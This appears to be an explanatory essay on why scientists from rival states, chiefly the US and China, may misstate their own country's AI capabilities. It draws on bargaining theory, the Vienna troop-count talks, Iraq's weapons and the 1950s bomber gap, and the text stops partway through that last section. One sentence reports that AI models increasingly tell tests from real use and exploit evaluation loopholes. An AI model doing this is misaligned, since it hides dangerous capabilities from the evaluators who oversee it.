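# Why scientists from rival states may misstate their own country's AI capabilities, and how joint inquiries can allow for it

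## Who reports a country's AI capabilities, and what outsiders can check

Governments, companies and scientists all make statements about how capable their own country's AI systems are. These statements are especially important between rivals, above all the United States and China, because each side can measure only part of what the other has built. For the rest, it relies on people who may gain or lose from what they report. This problem is clearest when scientists from the two countries work together to establish facts.

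Suppose a dozen American and Chinese scientists meet in Shanghai for two days, none of them on official business. The chair asks how good each country's best systems are at finding security flaws in software. An engineer from an American company has seen the scores of a model her employer has not released, and she has signed an agreement not to discuss it. A Chinese professor has tested every public model he could get and has heard rumours about the others. Two researchers from state institutes, one from each country, have read results that their governments treat as secret. All four answer the question while the other participants take notes.

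That meeting is invented, but Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, attended several real ones in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, paraphrased for NPR what he now hears from Chinese participants: "we know we're not at parity in some of these areas". That may be a frank estimate, but it is also a convenient thing to tell Americans if China would like them to worry less. If an American told the same meeting that Chinese laboratories had nearly caught up, the listeners would have the same difficulty judging whether the speaker was being frank.

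### Unofficial talks and joint inquiries

Diplomats call such a meeting a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival states talk unofficially and do not negotiate for their governments. Official talks are called Track I. Think tanks and universities often host Track II dialogues, and the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit, runs several. Some of these dialogues last for years. R. David Edelman, a guest on the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva*, has taken part in one on AI and national security for seven years.

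Sacks told NPR that people speak more candidly in these meetings because they don't have to reach a public consensus. That is an advantage, but a limited one, because what people say there can still reach the other government. Sarah Beran, formerly the top China official on the US National Security Council, described how her side used Track II meetings after 2022 to float ideas for restoring contact between the two militaries, then took the ideas into formal negotiation. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) draws on interviews with former US officials, who value official AI safety talks partly for what Washington can learn from them about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

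So a scientist who describes her country's AI systems is usually speaking to more people than she can see. From here on, "audience" means a person or body whose actions depend on what they believe about the capabilities the speaker describes. An audience might be an investor, a general, or an official who decides on export controls, the legal limits on selling goods such as advanced AI chips to a rival.

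At most Track II meetings, participants exchange views and look for recommendations that both sides can accept. Joint fact-finding is a more demanding inquiry in which opposed parties together frame the questions, gather the evidence and write the findings. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, where parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals in parallel, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. It gives as examples a declaration that 27 countries and the European Union signed in Seoul, which was coordination, and a testing exercise that the American and British AI safety institutes ran together, which was collaboration. Joint fact-finding is a form of collaboration, and is much harder to arrange between rivals than a signed declaration. In adversarial collaboration,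 a related method on a smaller scale, people who disagree design a study together, having agreed beforehand which test will decide between them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the largest international effort to describe AI capabilities. An independent team wrote it as a summary of existing research, and experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The report lists China among the nominators but not the United States, though the list may be incomplete. Such a synthesis can settle a good deal about what the published evidence supports, but it doesn't let either country examine what the other has withheld.

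### Who is speaking

The engineer in the Shanghai hotel has a closer view than anyone else, but only of her own company. She may know little more about a competitor's unreleased models than her Chinese counterparts do. Companies in the same country do not routinely open their systems to each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, and even that plan covered only the public ones. Her employer also has investors, customers and trade secrets, which give her reasons to say more or less than she knows.

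Academics can speak more freely, but they usually know only what companies release or publish about the most advanced systems. Because academics publish their own work, other people can check much of what they claim. Many also already work with researchers in rival states. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and in AI safety China passed Britain in 2017 as the Americans' largest source of foreign co-authors. Universities and governments may expect academics to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and to consult the US Commerce Control List, which sets out goods and technologies under export control. A professor who becomes guarded halfway through an answer may therefore be worried about complying with these rules rather than hiding anything of interest.

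Staff of state institutes come closest to speaking for a government, even when they are invited in a private capacity. Some may have seen classified work or test results that companies shared in confidence. Bucknall and colleagues call the processes by which states manage the risks of cooperating with a rival "opaque", so a listener can seldom tell whether an official who says little is following a rule or doesn't know the answer. Reticence is justified on some subjects, such as tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, because they involve information that no government wants to give a rival.

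The categories overlap, and work can't always be assigned to one country. Microsoft, an American company, set up a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced "deep residual nets", a design that greatly advanced the field. That could be counted as either country's capability. Even where nationality is clear, nobody at the table can fully answer the question "how capable is your country?", because the engineer knows only one company's part and the people from the institutes know only what their governments let them see.

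### What an outsider can check

"AI capability" covers at least six different things, and they differ greatly in how much they reveal to someone on the outside.

| Part of capability | What an outsider can check | What stays with insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | Performance, by running tests on the model | How the developer trained it; whether a stronger version exists |
| Unreleased models | Almost nothing, unless the developer grants access | Their number, their scores, sometimes their existence |
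| Computing power | Size and power supply of large sites, from satellite images; reported chip sales | Chips bought through intermediaries; how much of the total goes to AI, and to which projects |
| Training cost | A rough estimate from the model's size, published details and chip prices | Failed runs, earlier experiments, salaries |
| Military use | Purchases, exercises, published doctrine | What the systems do in service and how far commanders rely on them |
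| Speed of AI-assisted research | The pace of papers and releases | How much of the work AI did |

Outsiders are best able to check the first row. Anyone with access to a released model can ask it questions and count the right answers. The results are verifiable evidence, meaning material that the other side can check for itself, such as a test it runs or a site it measures. In July 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, third in the world shortly after its release. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Outsiders could establish both rankings without relying on Moonshot's word. A true statement about rankings can also quickly go out of date. A Chinese scientist who told a meeting in September that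 his country had the world's third-best model would have been giving a ranking that was correct in July but had since changed.

Good access to a system does not guarantee an accurate measurement of its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This problem affects developers as well as rivals, so an engineer can report her own laboratory's score faithfully and still be wrong about what the system can do.

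For the items lower in the table, outsiders measure something related to the capability and infer the rest. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but two laboratories with equal computing power may build models of different quality. The phrase "training cost" also has no fixed meaning. One company may count only the final run that produced the model, while another includes failed attempts and staff, and both figures can be accurate. Even insiders have to guess at the speed of AI-assisted research, because they would need to know how fast the same people would have worked without the AI.

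In the second row, outsiders usually have nothing to measure. The engineer's claims in Shanghai about her employer's unreleased model are cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make, that bind nobody and that cannot be checked. Such claims may still be true. Some can be checked once the company releases the model, but the meeting may be long over by then.

### Four ways to misstate a capability

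Speakers overstate their own side's capability when they claim more than their evidence supports, and understate it when they claim less. Claims are judged against the speaker's evidence rather than the truth, which the speaker may not know either.

In an invented example, a laboratory's best unreleased model completes 60 of 100 hard programming tasks, and its public model completes 35. One of the laboratory's scientists is taking part in a joint inquiry and knows both figures.

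She could make a false claim, either overstating the result by telling the meeting that the unreleased model completes 80 tasks or understating it by saying "about 40". She could also tell a selective truth. Suppose that 20 of the tasks involve repairing old code and the model completed 19 of them. If she reports that result and leaves out the other 80 tasks, her statement is accurate, but her listeners will think the system is nearly perfect. She could understate the result by being vague, describing the model as "broadly in line with what is already public". She could defend that wording later, even though the unreleased model completes 60 tasks and the public one completes 35. Finally, she could say nothing when a colleague from another institution, thinking of the public model, tells the room that her laboratory's best system completes 35 tasks.

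People often have a duty to stay silent. A scientist who openly declines to discuss unreleased models has misstated nothing, because her listeners know which topic she has left out. The case above is different because the scientist knows that her listeners are forming a particular false belief and that her silence encourages it. Selective truth has a similar grey area, since nobody can report everything. The useful check is whether learning the omitted facts would change a listener's estimate much. The false claim may be the easiest of the four for a joint inquiry to deal with, at least where tests are possible, because it contains a number that a test can disprove.

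None of these labels proves dishonesty. If the tests were faulty and the model could actually complete 75 tasks, the scientist who reports 60 is mistaken but has not understated anything. Motivated reasoning is a harder case. It is sincere judgement pulled towards the conclusion a person wants or is expected to reach. A proud engineer may look at mixed results, remember the good ones and announce a figure she believes, but it is still an overstatement if her evidence doesn't support it.

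The claims discussed so far are about the speaker's own side. Overestimating a rival's capability is threat inflation, which needs separate treatment because people know a rival's systems in a different way from their own. ABC News reported that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article naming Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of how AI could make software weaknesses easier to find and "weaponize". In the same report, Sacks called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Chen was describing the other country's systems from outside, while Sacks was comparing the two countries' models, which involves claims about both. An American who puts China three months behind could be overrating Chinese models or underrating American ones, and a listener can't tell which from that statement alone. The remark about parity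 that Shanahan heard is ambiguous in the same way, so an inquiry does better to ask each side for its own results before anyone discusses the gap. Nothing in the reporting suggests that any of these three misstated anything.

### The diplomatic setting in late 2026

Official contact on AI between the two governments is more recent and more limited than academic contact. The two presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023, and Bucknall and colleagues count one intergovernmental dialogue dedicated to it in 2024, held in Geneva in May. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan credits years of quiet Track II work with making the agreement possible.

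Chow reported that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a new round of AI safety talks. They then agreed on a formal dialogue during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States on 23–25 September. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two things, but used its preferred name, the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and promised the exchange "by" November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. The differences in wording are slight, but the two governments used different terms for the subject of the same agreement.

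The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue should help to avoid misunderstandings and that the two sides would share methods for testing models. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The public signals that week were mixed, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in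 charge of military AI* (2026). Until one of them does, outsiders have no agreed behaviour to check for in the military row of the table.

Unreleased models pose a harder problem for the dialogue. If American companies have systems well beyond those they offer the public, a Chinese scientist who tests every American model on the market will still underestimate what those companies have. An American who tests only released Chinese models runs the same risk. The exchange that Bessent described would help with part of this problem, because shared testing methods would let both countries describe their unreleased models in the same units. But neither country would learn the other's scores unless the other chose to share them.

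## Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Rival governments might both be safer if they knew how their best models compare, yet they don't exchange scores. Political scientists have long studied a broader version of this puzzle. War harms every side, so rivals who knew each other's strength should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) explained why they may fail to, and much of his explanation concerns what each side is willing to reveal about itself.

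### Why rivals do not pool what they know

Fearon imagines two states bargaining over $100, with a war that would cost each of them $20. If each thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, it values the war at $30 (half of $100, less the $20 cost), and both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30. If each is certain it would win, it values the war at $80 and will accept nothing less, but no division of $100 gives both sides $80. Milder optimism can also rule out a deal, because with these costs no acceptable division exists once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent, for example when each puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent.

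Fearon wants to know whether fully rational leaders could still end up fighting. He therefore sets aside two explanations for why well-informed governments might both expect to win: nationalism might cloud their judgement, or the question might be so complicated that competent analysts disagree. Rational people with the same information should arrive at the same odds, so two rational governments that both expect to win must have different information. Each knows things about its own weapons, plans and allies that the other doesn't.

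That explanation is incomplete. A rational leader who knows that the rival has secrets should distrust his own estimate, and both leaders would gain by pooling their information, because a shared estimate would show them which bargains are better than war. So ignorance can't be the root cause of war unless something stops them from sharing what they know. Fearon argues that leaders mislead each other because each wants the best terms he can get, even though both want to avoid a war. A state that seems stronger than it is may deter a challenger or win a concession, and one that hides its strength may keep an enemy from preparing.

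Fearon tests this by letting one state make an announcement before the other decides how much to take from the first. Suppose the second state would take less after a fierce announcement than after a mild one. The first state would then always make the fierce one, even if it couldn't back up its words. The second state would know this and learn nothing from the announcement, so the risk of war would be the same as if the first had stayed silent. He allows for exceptions when an announcement carries a penalty for the state making it or when the parties deal with each other often enough to build reputations. Formal work on credibility specifies how far these exceptions extend.

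Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought their forces could almost certainly beat Japan's. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region than Russia had on Japan's, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Most historians, as he reads them, think Japan would have settled if Russia had made real concessions. Yet Japan couldn't gain by correcting the Russian estimate. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and to convince them Japan would have had to reveal its plan of attack, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

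Fearon admits that nobody had yet worked out the theory of this last kind of concealment. He also treats each state as a single actor, an assumption that is harder to defend when the talks are among a dozen scientists. But his core argument requires only private information, partly conflicting interests, and statements that are as easy to make when false as when true. Claims about unreleased AI models meet all three conditions, even when nobody is thinking about war.

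### What a speaker gains by sounding stronger or weaker

Deterrence is the most familiar reason to overstate. In 1987, East Germany's defence minister, Heinz Kessler, told his counterparts in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, that it had to show disarmament was possible while "not feeding any doubts regarding the defensive ability of the fraternal states", because doubts might tempt NATO into something rash (remarks enclosed with Kessler 1987, *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker*). Nikita Khrushchev's claims about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s are the best-known attempt to deter with words.

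Some strategists openly recommend overstating capabilities. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) proposed that the United States sometimes hint at military capabilities it does not have, to complicate a rival's planning and make it spend money on defences. He thought that poorly understood areas of science and technology might suit this purpose, and much of AI would fit that description. Mahnken heads an independent research institute in Washington and was not announcing policy. He also observed that China and Russia had already disclosed advanced capabilities selectively, and warned that some of what they displayed might be "too good to be true". A Chinese scientist who reads his proposal has reason to be just as suspicious of American hints.

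Apparent strength also helps in negotiations. A government that seems to be months from a dangerous system can demand large concessions for agreeing not to build it, even if its laboratories are nowhere near doing so. Prestige helps it gather allies too because, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, countries tend to side with likely winners. He recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet designers crowded missiles and antennae onto the upper decks of Cold War warships, where everyone could see them, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American ships were better but looked worse, so onlookers got the comparison wrong without anyone making a false statement.

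Companies and laboratories have their own financial reasons to misstate their capabilities. Companies have an incentive to overstate because investors and customers pay for capability, although laws against misleading investors make some false claims risky. Research funding can push a laboratory either way. A director who wants a bigger grant can overstate by telling the ministry that a breakthrough is close, or understate by saying that the rival is pulling ahead and only more money will close the gap. Both are common ways to ask for money.

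The reasons to understate mostly involve avoiding a limit that someone else might impose. If officials tighten export controls when a rival seems to be catching up, the rival's engineers benefit from seeming further behind. A developer whose legal duties begin at some level of capability would rather fall just below it. In arms control, a side that reports fewer weapons may have fewer to give up. A government may also play down its progress so that the other side doesn't speed up in response. This can be well meant, since the speaker may think a race would be bad for both countries.

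Export controls can also give scientists a reason to overstate. An engineer who wants the controls lifted might argue that they have failed and that his country builds excellent systems without the forbidden chips. To judge whether he is more likely to overstate or understate, a listener would need to know whether he expects officials to respond to his country's success by tightening the controls or by dropping them.

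### A strong state that pretends to be weak

Surprise is the hardest of these motives to reconcile with ordinary bargaining, in which a strong state wants others to know its strength. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* supplied the theory that Fearon had found missing. It begins with Korea in the autumn of 1950, when the United States had to decide whether to send its troops north of the 38th parallel. American officials judged the risk of Chinese intervention negligible, partly because they saw no sign that China was preparing to fight. In late November the American command still thought that China had at most about 70,000 troops in Korea, facing over 440,000 under the United Nations. China had actually moved in more than 300,000, who hid by day and stood still when aircraft passed over.

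China may have wanted to keep the Americans away from its border, but it had hidden the one thing that might have stopped them. Slantchev's model shows how this could have been sensible. A state that knows whether it is strong or weak makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand of a rival that doesn't know. If the rival rejects the demand, it decides whether to buy extra arms, based on what the demand has led it to believe about the state's strength, and then the two go to war.

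The following made-up numbers, which satisfy Slantchev's conditions, illustrate the trade-off. The prize is worth 100, each side loses 5 in a war, and the rival gives up another 10 if it arms. A strong state wins 90 per cent of the time against an unarmed rival and 70 per cent against an armed one, while a weak state wins 30 and 25 per cent of the time respectively. Before subtracting the 10 it gives up, the rival therefore gains 20 by arming against a strong state and only 5 against a weak one. It does better by arming if it puts the chance of facing a strong state above (10 − 5) ÷ (20 − 5), or one in three.

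If the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak, Slantchev's equations allow more than one stable outcome. In one of them, a weak state always demands 55, while a strong state demands 85 half the time and 55 the other half. The rival rejects the demand for 85 three times in four, and arms. It rejects the demand for 55 half the time, and doesn't arm. The strong state averages 70 with either demand. Demanding 85 gets it 85 if the rival accepts, but more often leads to a war worth 65. Demanding 55 gets it either 55 or a war against an unprepared rival, which is worth 85. Neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour.

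A modest demand is thus poor evidence of weakness. In this example, hearing one lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that it faces a strong state only from one half to one third. Slantchev also finds that feints become rarer when arming is cheap and, less obviously, when being caught unprepared would be especially damaging. In both cases a sensible rival prepares anyway, so a strong state has less to gain by feigning weakness.

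The model leaves out inspectors, investors and allies, and assumes that a rejected demand always ends in war, so its numbers can't safely be applied to an argument about chips. Its question of whether a capability is worth more if the other side is unready for it is still relevant. Surprise clearly could add to the value of an AI system that finds flaws in a rival's software, because the rival can repair the flaws once it knows about them. It adds very little to the value of a system that translates documents well.

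### When a secret capability is worth revealing

Governments also face this choice during years of peacetime competition. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, proposed that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should ask whether the capability is unique and whether the rival could counter it. A government that has other ways of doing the same job loses less by revealing one of them. If a countermeasure would be slow or expensive, the capability will keep working after the rival sees it. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal* (2020), likewise predicted that states are more likely to signal a capability that they can duplicate and that rivals may be unable to counter.

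The 2017 examples are at opposite ends of the range. According to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING, for interfering with the Soviet system of military command. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so the Americans had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet air defences shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of their radio traffic. The ability to intercept low-level voice messages was useful but hardly unique, and changing procedures would have been expensive for the Soviet forces, which were slow to change. By accepting this small loss, the Americans could show that the Soviet account of the shooting was false.

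Both conditions can change without warning. In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines very successfully and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet navy would make its boats quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to regain part of the advantage they had lost.

A government can also take a middle course, showing what a system can do while hiding how it works. The United States seems to have done this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that the technology worked while feeding it misleading technical details. Holmes thinks good strategists should generally aim for this middle course. He adds that a weapon kept too secret for realistic practice may perform worse than its owners expect when they need it. A government can therefore be wrong about its own hidden capability.

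For AI, this suggests that governments will be more willing to reveal general test scores than particular uses. If a government says its model can find serious flaws in widely used software, a rival gets only a general warning, whereas a list of the flaws would let the rival repair them. A joint inquiry can expect better cooperation if it asks for test scores rather than particular uses.

### The troop count in Vienna

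The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna in October 1973. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to the same ceiling in Central Europe, about 700,000 ground troops each. Each side's cut would depend on how many soldiers it started with, so the Warsaw Pact had an obvious motive to understate its troop numbers, and NATO had a motive to overestimate them.

Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, reports that NATO put the Pact's ground forces at 925,000 at the start of the talks. The Pact gave no figure of its own until June 1976, when it reported 805,000. NATO's estimate for the same date was more than 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the Pact would have had to withdraw 105,000 soldiers by its own count, close to the 91,000 required of NATO, but more than 260,000 by NATO's estimate.

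NATO governments were reporting the gap before the Pact's report came out, so they did not invent it in reply. In October 1975 the British defence secretary told Parliament that NATO had 780,000 ground troops and the Pact about 150,000 more, according to Hansard's *NATO and Warsaw Pact force levels*. A CIA briefing (1976) put the Pact at 950,000 and NATO at 790,000. These estimates may share errors, since allied governments exchange intelligence, but they had been fairly steady before the quarrel began.

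The figures don't prove that the Pact understated its forces, either. Understating them would mean that its officials reported fewer soldiers than their own records supported, and Brady thought the two sides might have been counting different people. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, whereas the Pact counted those who did jobs that normally belong to ground forces. Such differences can be large even among allies. Dmitry Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, once told his allies that East Germany's army amounted to 0.9 per cent of its population. Kessler corrected the figure to 1.6 per cent. Yazov apologised, having counted only the part of the army assigned to the alliance's joint forces.

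Neither side would give the other what it needed to settle the dispute. NATO asked for figures for each division and a long discussion of the counting rules. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how its forces were organised, and that more detail might not explain the gap. Both positions were reasonable, which made the dispute harder to settle. In 1978 the Pact accepted the common ceiling, but only on its own figures, and when both sides updated their numbers in 1980, a gap of about 150,000 appeared again. In February 1988 the Federation of American Scientists, or FAS, still described the talks as deadlocked over troop data and verification. The talks closed a year later without a treaty, after a dispute over numbers had held them up for most of their fifteen years, as the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported.

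The disagreement over troop numbers was not the only obstacle. Bluth, a professor of international studies who used newly opened archives, found that the Pact wanted to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's army, so an agreed count might not have produced a treaty. But without an agreed count, negotiators who accepted a common ceiling could not tell how many soldiers would have to go home.

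By 1988 the Pact's incentives had changed. In the *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), Yazov tells his colleagues they must publish exact figures, because Western intelligence would notice numbers that were too low and accuse them of lying, while inspectors checking on the spot would expose numbers that were too high. He believed NATO already knew the true numbers to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks.

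In January 1989 the Pact published its figures and reported 59,500 tanks, while NATO had estimated 51,500. Either NATO knew less than Yazov supposed, or the two alliances were still counting different things. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data* that American officials suspected the Pact had adjusted the data somewhat but welcomed the openness. The prospect of being checked had changed what a Soviet minister thought it prudent to say, even though the checks were far from perfect.

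### Iraq's two audiences

In Vienna the Pact had reason to misstate its forces in only one direction, but Saddam Hussein had reasons both to understate his weapons and to overstate them. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and Saddam had to convince inspectors that he had nothing left before sanctions would end. But Iraq had fought Iran from 1980 to 1988, and he believed that chemical weapons had helped to stop Iranian offensives, so he didn't want Iran to know that they were gone.

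The fullest study of Saddam's weapons and intentions is the *Comprehensive Report* (2004) of the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion. It is usually called the Duelfer report, after the team's head, Charles Duelfer. The team concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and found no credible sign that it had resumed production. It judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild the capability once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran. In the meantime he tried to cooperate enough to end the sanctions without looking defenceless to his neighbours.

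Saddam Hussein couldn't give the inspectors and Iran separate messages, because Iran could read the inspectors' reports. Iraq officially denied having weapons of mass destruction but often behaved as if it had them. According to the Duelfer report, even senior Iraqi officers learned only in late 2002 that they would have to face an American invasion without such weapons, and their morale suffered.

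The evidence about Saddam's motive is weaker than the evidence about the weapons. The team found no written plan for reviving the programmes, and it relied heavily on interviews with captured officials, who had reasons to slant their accounts. Saddam told an FBI interviewer in June 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the US reaction if he kept inspectors out. Iraq's behaviour was probably also partly due to the difficulty of proving that it had disarmed. It had destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and without good records, so it would have struggled to prove this even if it had tried its hardest.

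A scientist at a US–China meeting has a milder form of the same problem. A statement that reassures the other delegation may alarm her company's investors. If she overstates her system's abilities to impress a minister at home, the rival's export-control officials may hear of it. When a joint inquiry publishes its findings, all these audiences read the same text, so a participant who has told them different things will find it hard to agree to any wording.

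### The scientist's own reasons

A state's experts can have very different interests from the state itself, as some of Saddam's subordinates did. David Kay, who led the Iraq Survey Group before Duelfer, told the New York Times in January 2004 that in the regime's last years Saddam had dealt directly with weapons scientists and paid for projects that nobody else examined. Some scientists took the money and faked the work. They needed Saddam to believe that his weapons programmes were going well, even though Iraq needed foreigners to believe that it had none. An intercepted progress report from these scientists would have looked sincere because it was written for a domestic audience, but it would have greatly overstated Iraq's capability.

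Fear can also make the same scientist understate his country's capabilities. A researcher who might lose his job for failure will exaggerate to his superiors, but if he might go to prison for revealing secrets, he will be vague with foreigners. Listeners at a Track II meeting hear only the vague account, and intelligence officers may see only the exaggerated one.

Scientists usually advance their careers through success, which tends to encourage overstatement, but concern for their reputation abroad can restrain them. Foreign colleagues can rerun a published test, and people who have met every year for seven years will remember a claim that turned out to be unfounded. This is one of the exceptions Fearon allowed for. Concern for reputation discourages overstatement much more effectively when others can eventually check the claim than when it concerns a system that never leaves the laboratory.

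A scientist who wants restraint may misstate her country's AI progress out of principle. She might understate it to foreigners so that they don't race to catch up, and overstate it at home to frighten legislators into regulating. Her government may want to do the reverse, overstating progress to deter foreigners and understating it to keep legislators calm.

Governments do have some control over this, because they can choose whom to send. Green and Long note that very few American officials have a full picture of the country's secret military programmes, and that those who do are senior and very busy. A state that wants to seem weaker than it is could send honest scientists who know nothing about its best systems. They would report everything their evidence supports, but the other side would still come away with too low an estimate. An inquiry therefore has to ask what each participant has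 been allowed to see.

### Which way to expect a claim to lean

The motives can be sorted by audience and by what the speaker has at stake. All the entries concern claims about the speaker's own side.

| Audience | What is at stake | Likely direction | What would reverse or cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's military | Deterring an attack or threat | Overstatement | The capability works only by surprise, or is easy to counter |
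| A rival's negotiators | A better price for restraint | Overstatement | The terms set cuts by how much each side admits to having |
| Treaty negotiators setting a common ceiling | The size of one's own cuts | Understatement | Cuts are an equal percentage of declared totals, so inflated totals leave more behind |
| A rival's export-control officials | Access to chips and other goods | Understatement | The speaker wants to show that the controls have failed |
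| Domestic regulators | Avoiding new duties | Understatement | The speaker wants regulation, or hopes it will burden competitors |
| Investors and customers | Money | Overstatement | Legal penalties, or tests that buyers can run |
| Allies and undecided countries | Support and prestige | Overstatement | They would share less of the burden with a strong partner |
| A rival that might speed up | Avoiding a race | Understatement | The speaker thinks that a large lead would discourage the rival |
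| A ministry that funds research | The next budget | None | "Nearly there" and "falling behind" can both win money |
| Superiors who punish failure | Job or safety | Overstatement | They punish disclosure more severely than failure |
| Foreign scientific colleagues | Reputation | Towards accuracy | Nobody will ever be able to check |

A speaker may have reason to overstate to one audience and understate to another when both will hear the same statement. If a listener can't tell which audience the speaker cares about more, the listener can't predict whether the speaker will overstate or understate. Iraq was in this position, and it is probably common in AI, where a company may face investors, regulators and a rival government in the same week. The listener also can't predict the direction when the speaker doesn't know the answer, or when the state's interest and the scientist's own conflict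 and are about equally strong.

Even a clear entry shows only the direction in which a claim might depart from the evidence, not whether it does or by how much.

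## The bomber gap and the missile gap

Twice in the 1950s, American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States, first in long-range bombers and then, after 1957, in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Politicians and journalists called these supposed leads the bomber gap and the missile gap, but neither ever existed. Soviet leaders did overstate their forces, as a weaker side has reason to do when it is trying to deter a stronger one. But American analysts also made errors that had little to do with Soviet claims, so in both cases the listener inflated the threat as well as the speaker.

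### The bombers over Moscow

The Americans were worried about a four-engined Soviet jet bomber they called the Bison. The Soviet air force showed one at the 1954 May Day parade. A year later, Western observers watching rehearsals for the next parade saw as many as ten in the air together. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), an intelligence paper dated 27 April, describes how the US Air Force interpreted the sighting. Analysts had previously expected about 50 of the bombers to be in service by mid-1957. The Air Force inferred from the ten aircraft that at least 17 existed, that production had begun the previous August, and that Soviet factories would have built 247 by the end of 1957.

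The alarm became public in May, when the magazine *Aviation Week* accused senior civilian officials of "a deliberate deception" for not disclosing what had flown over Moscow, according to Papers Past's newspaper report *New Russian Planes*. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, reprints the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of the Soviet Aviation Day air display on 13 July, where American attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. The Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union owned about twice as many as the 28 it had shown.

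The evidence is weak for the popular explanation that the pilots flew out of sight, turned round and came past again. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says only that the same ten aircraft "appear to have been" flown round in different formations, giving the impression of at least 20. Arms Control Wonk (2012) says ten aircraft of two types, Bisons and turboprop Bears, passed the stand six times. Kaplan writes that analysts began to speculate about a second pass only years later, and that nobody has confirmed it. The accounts differ on which aircraft flew, how often they passed and how many the Americans thought they saw. CIA economists who doubted the Air Force's figures suggested a simpler explanation, that the Soviet air force had flown every Bison it owned.

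Even if the trick happened, it can't have started the scare, because the Air Force had forecast 247 bombers eleven weeks before the display.

### From a few dozen aircraft to a forecast of 700

In March 1956 the American intelligence agencies estimated, in a joint forecast known as a National Intelligence Estimate, that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear bombers in service. They expected it to have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

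The forecasts were based only partly on the air displays. According to Kaplan, analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory in Moscow from captured German aerial photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster at the rate manufacturers had seen in American plants, and that a second factory would follow. Time magazine, however, reported that the Russians seemed to have nothing comparable to Boeing's semi-automated plant in Seattle. Analysts also believed that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500 bombers, and they interpreted the evidence in light of this supposed need. The 1956 estimate acknowledged that it relied partly on "judgments of how Soviet leaders may assess their future requirements" and that its 1959 figures could not be given with confidence.

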